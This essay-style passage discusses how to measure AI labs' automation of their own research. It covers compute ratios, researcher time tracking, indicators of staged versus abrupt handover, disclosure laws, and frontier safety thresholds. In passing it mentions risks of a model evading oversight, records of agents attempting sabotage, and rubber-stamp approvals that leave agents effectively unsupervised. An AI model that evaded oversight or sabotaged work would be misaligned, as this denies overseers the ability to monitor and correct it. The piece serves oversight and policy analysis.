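The capital share of a lab's research spending should rise as agents take over work that the lab used to pay people for. But it lags behind this change and can rise for other reasons. Suppose a lab spends $4 billion a year on research compute and $1 billion on researchers, a capital share of 80 per cent. The share would rise to 89 per cent if the lab doubled its compute to run bigger experiments, but also if it halved its staff because agents could do their work on the existing computers.

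A breakdown of compute by use would help to tell these cases apart. Labs track their compute closely because they have to reserve chips months ahead for large training runs. The most useful figure is the ratio of compute used to run models for the lab's own staff to compute used to run them for customers, because it helps to separate automation from the growth of the company. This ratio rises as soon as staff use agents more, but it would also rise if customer demand fell, and more efficient models could lower internal use while agents did just as much work.

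OpenAI's figures show how fast a lab's internal use of agents can grow. According to The Rundown AI, the median researcher there used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, about four times as much as in mid-August, which is two doublings in about two months. Emberson reports much the same pace in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. No lab could keep that up for long, because after another ten doublings the median researcher would be using about $2.5 million worth of AI a day.

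Staff numbers are in a lab's personnel records, and outsiders can estimate them from sites such as LinkedIn. They are a poor guide to automation because people can become more valuable just before full automation, when they do only the tasks that still limit progress. A lab might then hire more researchers even as AI takes over most tasks. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, also suggests that agents could sideline people well before a lab changes whom it hires and fires.

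The kinds of people a lab hires may give earlier warning. If it lays off junior engineers and recruits more research scientists, its managers probably expect to automate engineering soon. OpenAI has also asked staff, hypothetically, how much of their team's headcount they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer among 101 respondents was 40 per cent.

### Researchers' time and AI's decisions

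Chan and colleagues suggest tracking how researchers spend their time with software that sorts what is on their screens into activities such as writing code, instructing agents and checking the agents' output. The lab would hold the data and would have to persuade its staff to accept the tracking. Time records change along with the work, so they lag less than staff numbers do. But they leave out time spent thinking away from the screen, such as on a walk, and they can change when the company's priorities do, even if the level of automation stays the same.

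Tracking how researchers divide their time can also miss a large speedup. Suppose a project takes a researcher 20 hours of coding and 20 hours of checking. With better agents, a similar project takes two hours of each. The researcher still spends half the time on checking, although the project needs only a tenth as much human work. Labs should therefore also record the human hours spent on each finished project.

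AI's role in decisions is harder to measure, but making decisions may be among the last work that people hand over to AI. A lab could attach a short survey to each major decision, such as launching a training run, dividing compute among teams or releasing a model. Staff would record whether AI had proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted with little change. Staff might understate AI's role to protect their reputations. The results would also reveal a lab's strategy, so labs are unlikely to publish them in detail.

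A list of what AI agents may do without approval could give early warning of automation, because a lab has to let agents start large training runs before they can do so routinely. But practice may differ from the official rules. If a manager approves every request without reading it, the agents are making the decisions, even though the rules require approval.

### Which measurements give early warning

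*When AI Builds AI*, by Toner and colleagues, distinguishes tests of ability from records of use. Tests can give early warning because AI can usually do a task before a lab relies on it, while records come later but describe real work. The paper draws on a July 2025 workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, with participants from AI companies, government, universities and non-profits.

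They rank research abilities from engineering at the bottom, through running experiments and proposing ideas, to strategy and leadership at the top. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two. Tests like Anthropic's comparison of researchers' next steps with Claude's have begun to cover proposing ideas, but a test of strategy would need something like a lab's private code, data and history of experiments. Good evidence about strategy and leadership might therefore arrive only shortly before full automation.

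Toner and colleagues suggest watching how long AI takes to climb from each rung to the next. This gives a rough forecast at best, because the rungs may not be equally far apart. They also want better tests of two general abilities that research needs: handling messy tasks, which have vague goals or depend on other people, and learning on the job. AI could score better on well-specified coding tasks without improving at either.

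Another sign is how long a lab uses a model internally before releasing it. A lab might hold back its best model because the model is worth more for research than for sale. But it might also delay a release to finish safety tests, so the length of the delay is weak evidence about the pace of automation unless the reason for it is known.

### What a staged and an abrupt handover would look like

The next table lists the signs to expect if AI's share of the work rises from half to 95 per cent over at least three years (staged) or within one year (abrupt). These predictions are inferences from the historical cases and the economic models, and no study has tested them.

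| Indicator | Staged handover | Abrupt handover |
|---|---|---|
| Phases of research that still need people | Agents take over one phase at a time, with a year or more between some of them | People remain in most phases, then leave several within months |
| Human hours per finished project | Fall by a similar fraction each year | Fall slowly, then perhaps tenfold within a year |
| Long tasks on which people have to step in | Become rarer at different times for different kinds of work | Become rare for most kinds of work at once |
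| Job structures | New posts, such as agent supervisor, last for years | New posts disappear before labs have settled what they involve |
| Spending on reorganisation | Stays high for years as teams rebuild procedures and tools | Brief, or small because agents fit existing work or reorganise it themselves |
| Gap in results between heavy and light users of agents | Narrows over years as good methods spread | Narrows within months because agents need little skill to direct |
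| Compute for internal agents, relative to customers' use | Rises steadily | Jumps when agents can work without being checked |
| Pace of model improvement | Rises in occasional steps, with long steady periods between them | Rises with each new model, for several models in a row |

The historical evidence is stronger for some rows than for others. If AI labs created lasting jobs, as AT&T's automated exchanges did, that would suggest that people still had a stable part in the research. The gap in output among French cotton mills took decades to narrow, so labs should compare what heavy and light users of agents achieve rather than what they spend.

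Spending on reorganisation is the weakest of the historical indicators. AT&T spent months preparing each city and then switched it in a day, so heavy spending could come before an abrupt change or accompany a slow one. Labs also publish no figures for this spending. To produce them, they would have to record the hours staff spend on new procedures, tests and tools, and much of that work looks like ordinary engineering in the accounts.

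Human hours per project and how often people need to step in are probably the best indicators, because they measure the checking that could keep research slow even after agents can do most of the tasks. According to The Rundown AI's report on OpenAI's November figures, the share of delegated tasks that agents finished without help rose between March and October 2026.

| Time the task would take a person | March | October | Growth in the odds of success | Time from 50% to 95% at that rate |
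|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 2.9-fold | 20 months |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 3.6-fold | 16 months |

The odds are successes divided by failures. Both results fall between abrupt and staged. But the mix of tasks changed over those months, so the results may partly reflect researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. The figures also leave out work that nobody gave to an agent, which may be the hardest to automate.

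### Why the same evidence fits rival views

Most of these indicators would look much the same before an abrupt change as they would during a staged handover. Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not settle the disagreement between experts, because the experts start from different assumptions about how research works.

Some workshop participants expected an explosion, in which AI does more and more of the research and each improvement speeds up the next. Automation can also fizzle out if AI does more of the research but new improvements become too hard to find. Progress may instead stay limited by the tasks AI can't do, as Amdahl's law implies. Or it may keep creating new kinds of work that only people can do, which the report calls an expanding pie. In that case, research could speed up a great deal while people stayed central to it.

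Under all four pictures, AI will write more code, so an increase doesn't help us choose between them. People can also explain away evidence that seems to contradict their view. In 2025, AI models were bad at using a mouse and keyboard. A sceptic could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expected an explosion could blame poor software tools and predict a rapid catch-up. Similarly, one person could see a rising share of automated tasks as the start of a feedback loop, and another could see it only as a sign that labs have automated the tasks that are easiest to describe and score.

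OpenAI's November interviews with its researchers are similarly ambiguous. The Rundown AI reports that the researchers credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped produce key pretraining insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. That could mean AI is starting to overcome the shortage of good ideas. But the researchers also criticised agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop", which fits the view that choosing ideas will remain a human job.

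Chan and colleagues also point out that if a single human activity, such as setting the direction of research, limits the pace, automating it could speed up progress dramatically but barely change AI's share of the work. Until that activity was automated, the metrics would look the same whether the bottleneck was going to last ten weeks or ten years.

The warning applies more to forecasting an abrupt change than to noticing one. If models were improving ten times as fast as before, a few months of test scores would show it, but those scores might exist only inside the lab. Toner and colleagues think an enormous acceleration could happen in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began to operate outside the company.

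A few observations could still separate the rival views:

- **How long new human tasks last.** If people keep finding new kinds of work that agents take years to learn, the pie is expanding. If agents learn each one within months, people are running out of such work.
- **Who chooses better projects.** A lab could give equal compute to projects chosen by agents and by researchers, then compare how much each set improved its models. If agents did as well, choosing projects would no longer be a reason to expect a lasting bottleneck.
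- **What better agents achieve without more compute.** A lab could give a new model to randomly chosen teams and hold every team's compute fixed. If the teams with the new model made little extra progress, compute or the difficulty of finding ideas would be limiting them.

The last two tests would slow a lab's progress somewhat, because it would have to run projects it thought weaker or keep its best model from some of its teams. Both tests would be more convincing if each side said in advance what results would change its mind, as Narayanan did in his conversation with Cotra.

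### What labs have to disclose

Most of the public evidence about automation comes from labs' voluntary releases, which Toner and colleagues call patchy. Collecting the data takes effort, some of the data would help competitors, and companies have a reason to publish whatever attracts investors. Chan and Huamani report that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety.

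In September 2026, OpenAI argued that the law should require it and other companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, and said it would keep publishing its own figures regardless. Its November report also compared the costs of agents and human staff, and described how researchers spend their time. Both are close to metrics that Chan and colleagues proposed.

Anthropic has published three measures: how much of its R&D is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it allocates compute. It also plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would check its safety practices, report incidents and monitor the three measures. This would be a large improvement on a company's own reports if the evaluators were free to publish what they found.

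Existing laws require much less. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and to send summaries of those assessments to the state. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, also concerns safety plans and serious incidents. Neither law requires a lab to report how much of its research is done by AI.

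The European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure of training compute, but Toner and colleagues concluded in January 2026 that neither the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI nor California's law did much to reveal the indicators they wanted. They add that the AI Act may not apply to a model that a company uses only internally and outside the EU. If so, an American lab could automate its research with a model that European regulators had no power to examine.

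### Thresholds for automated research

Labs have also set thresholds at which they promise stronger precautions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, rates a model "High" for self-improvement if its effect, relative to how researchers worked in 2024, is like giving each of them a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". The next level, "Critical", includes producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months.

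In February 2026 OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was below the High threshold. In its September report on the automated research intern, OpenAI did not discuss whether the system met that threshold. The system can do some tasks that take a skilled researcher days, even though "intern" sounds more junior than the threshold's mid-career engineer. The threshold's comparison with 2024 also gets harder each year, because researchers have to remember how they worked then.

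Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework includes one threshold for AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and another for AI that could replace any Google team working to improve AI at about the same cost. Google DeepMind reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had reached neither, but that assessment is now a year old.

The companies' thresholds are hard to compare. Anthropic's applies at twice the earlier pace of progress, while the pace criterion in OpenAI's Critical level applies at five times. As of 2025, Google DeepMind's threshold included no number. The three labs could therefore be progressing equally fast while only one reported crossing its threshold.

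### The costs of publishing, and metrics as targets

Disclosure can reduce a lab's lead. A detailed breakdown of compute would show competitors how much the lab uses for each kind of research, and a record of agents' attempts at sabotage could reveal weaknesses to attackers. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR agreed that the company could redact any non-public information, but kept the right to say when Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. Readers therefore know that important evidence exists, but they can't check METR's interpretation of it.

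Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report the most sensitive metrics to governments in confidence, possibly as industry-wide averages. Averages would be a poor way to detect an abrupt change. If AI's share of the work rose from 50 to 95 per cent at one of five labs and stayed at 50 per cent at the others, the average would rise only to 59 per cent. Governments would need each lab's figures, even if the public saw only the average.

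Strict disclosure laws could also reduce what governments learn. Some workshop participants who had worked in government said AI companies were quite willing to share information informally. If the law fixed what they had to disclose, companies might have lawyers review every answer, and the required figures could soon be out of date. Toner and colleagues suggest combining confidential reports to government with more general public ones, and protecting employees who reveal serious risks even when nobody has broken a law.

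Publishing a metric can make it less accurate because people start to work towards the number, an effect often called Goodhart's law. A lab could change its figures without changing its research. For example, a lab that wanted to impress investors could have agents write more code than it needed. A lab that feared regulation could keep a person approving every step without reading it, so that none of its research counted as fully autonomous.

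The danger is greater if a metric also determines when a lab has to stop. OpenAI's Pachocki has proposed that labs adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan responded in December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, but he also sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. For example, a lab at the limit could keep improving its models through reinforcement learning without crossing it.

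Using several metrics makes this kind of gaming harder, especially if they come from different sources. A lab can easily keep a person in the approval process for show, but time records would reveal that the person spent only seconds on each decision. Outside evaluators could also draw their own random samples of agents' work instead of relying on the lab's totals, though they would still depend on the lab for access to complete records.
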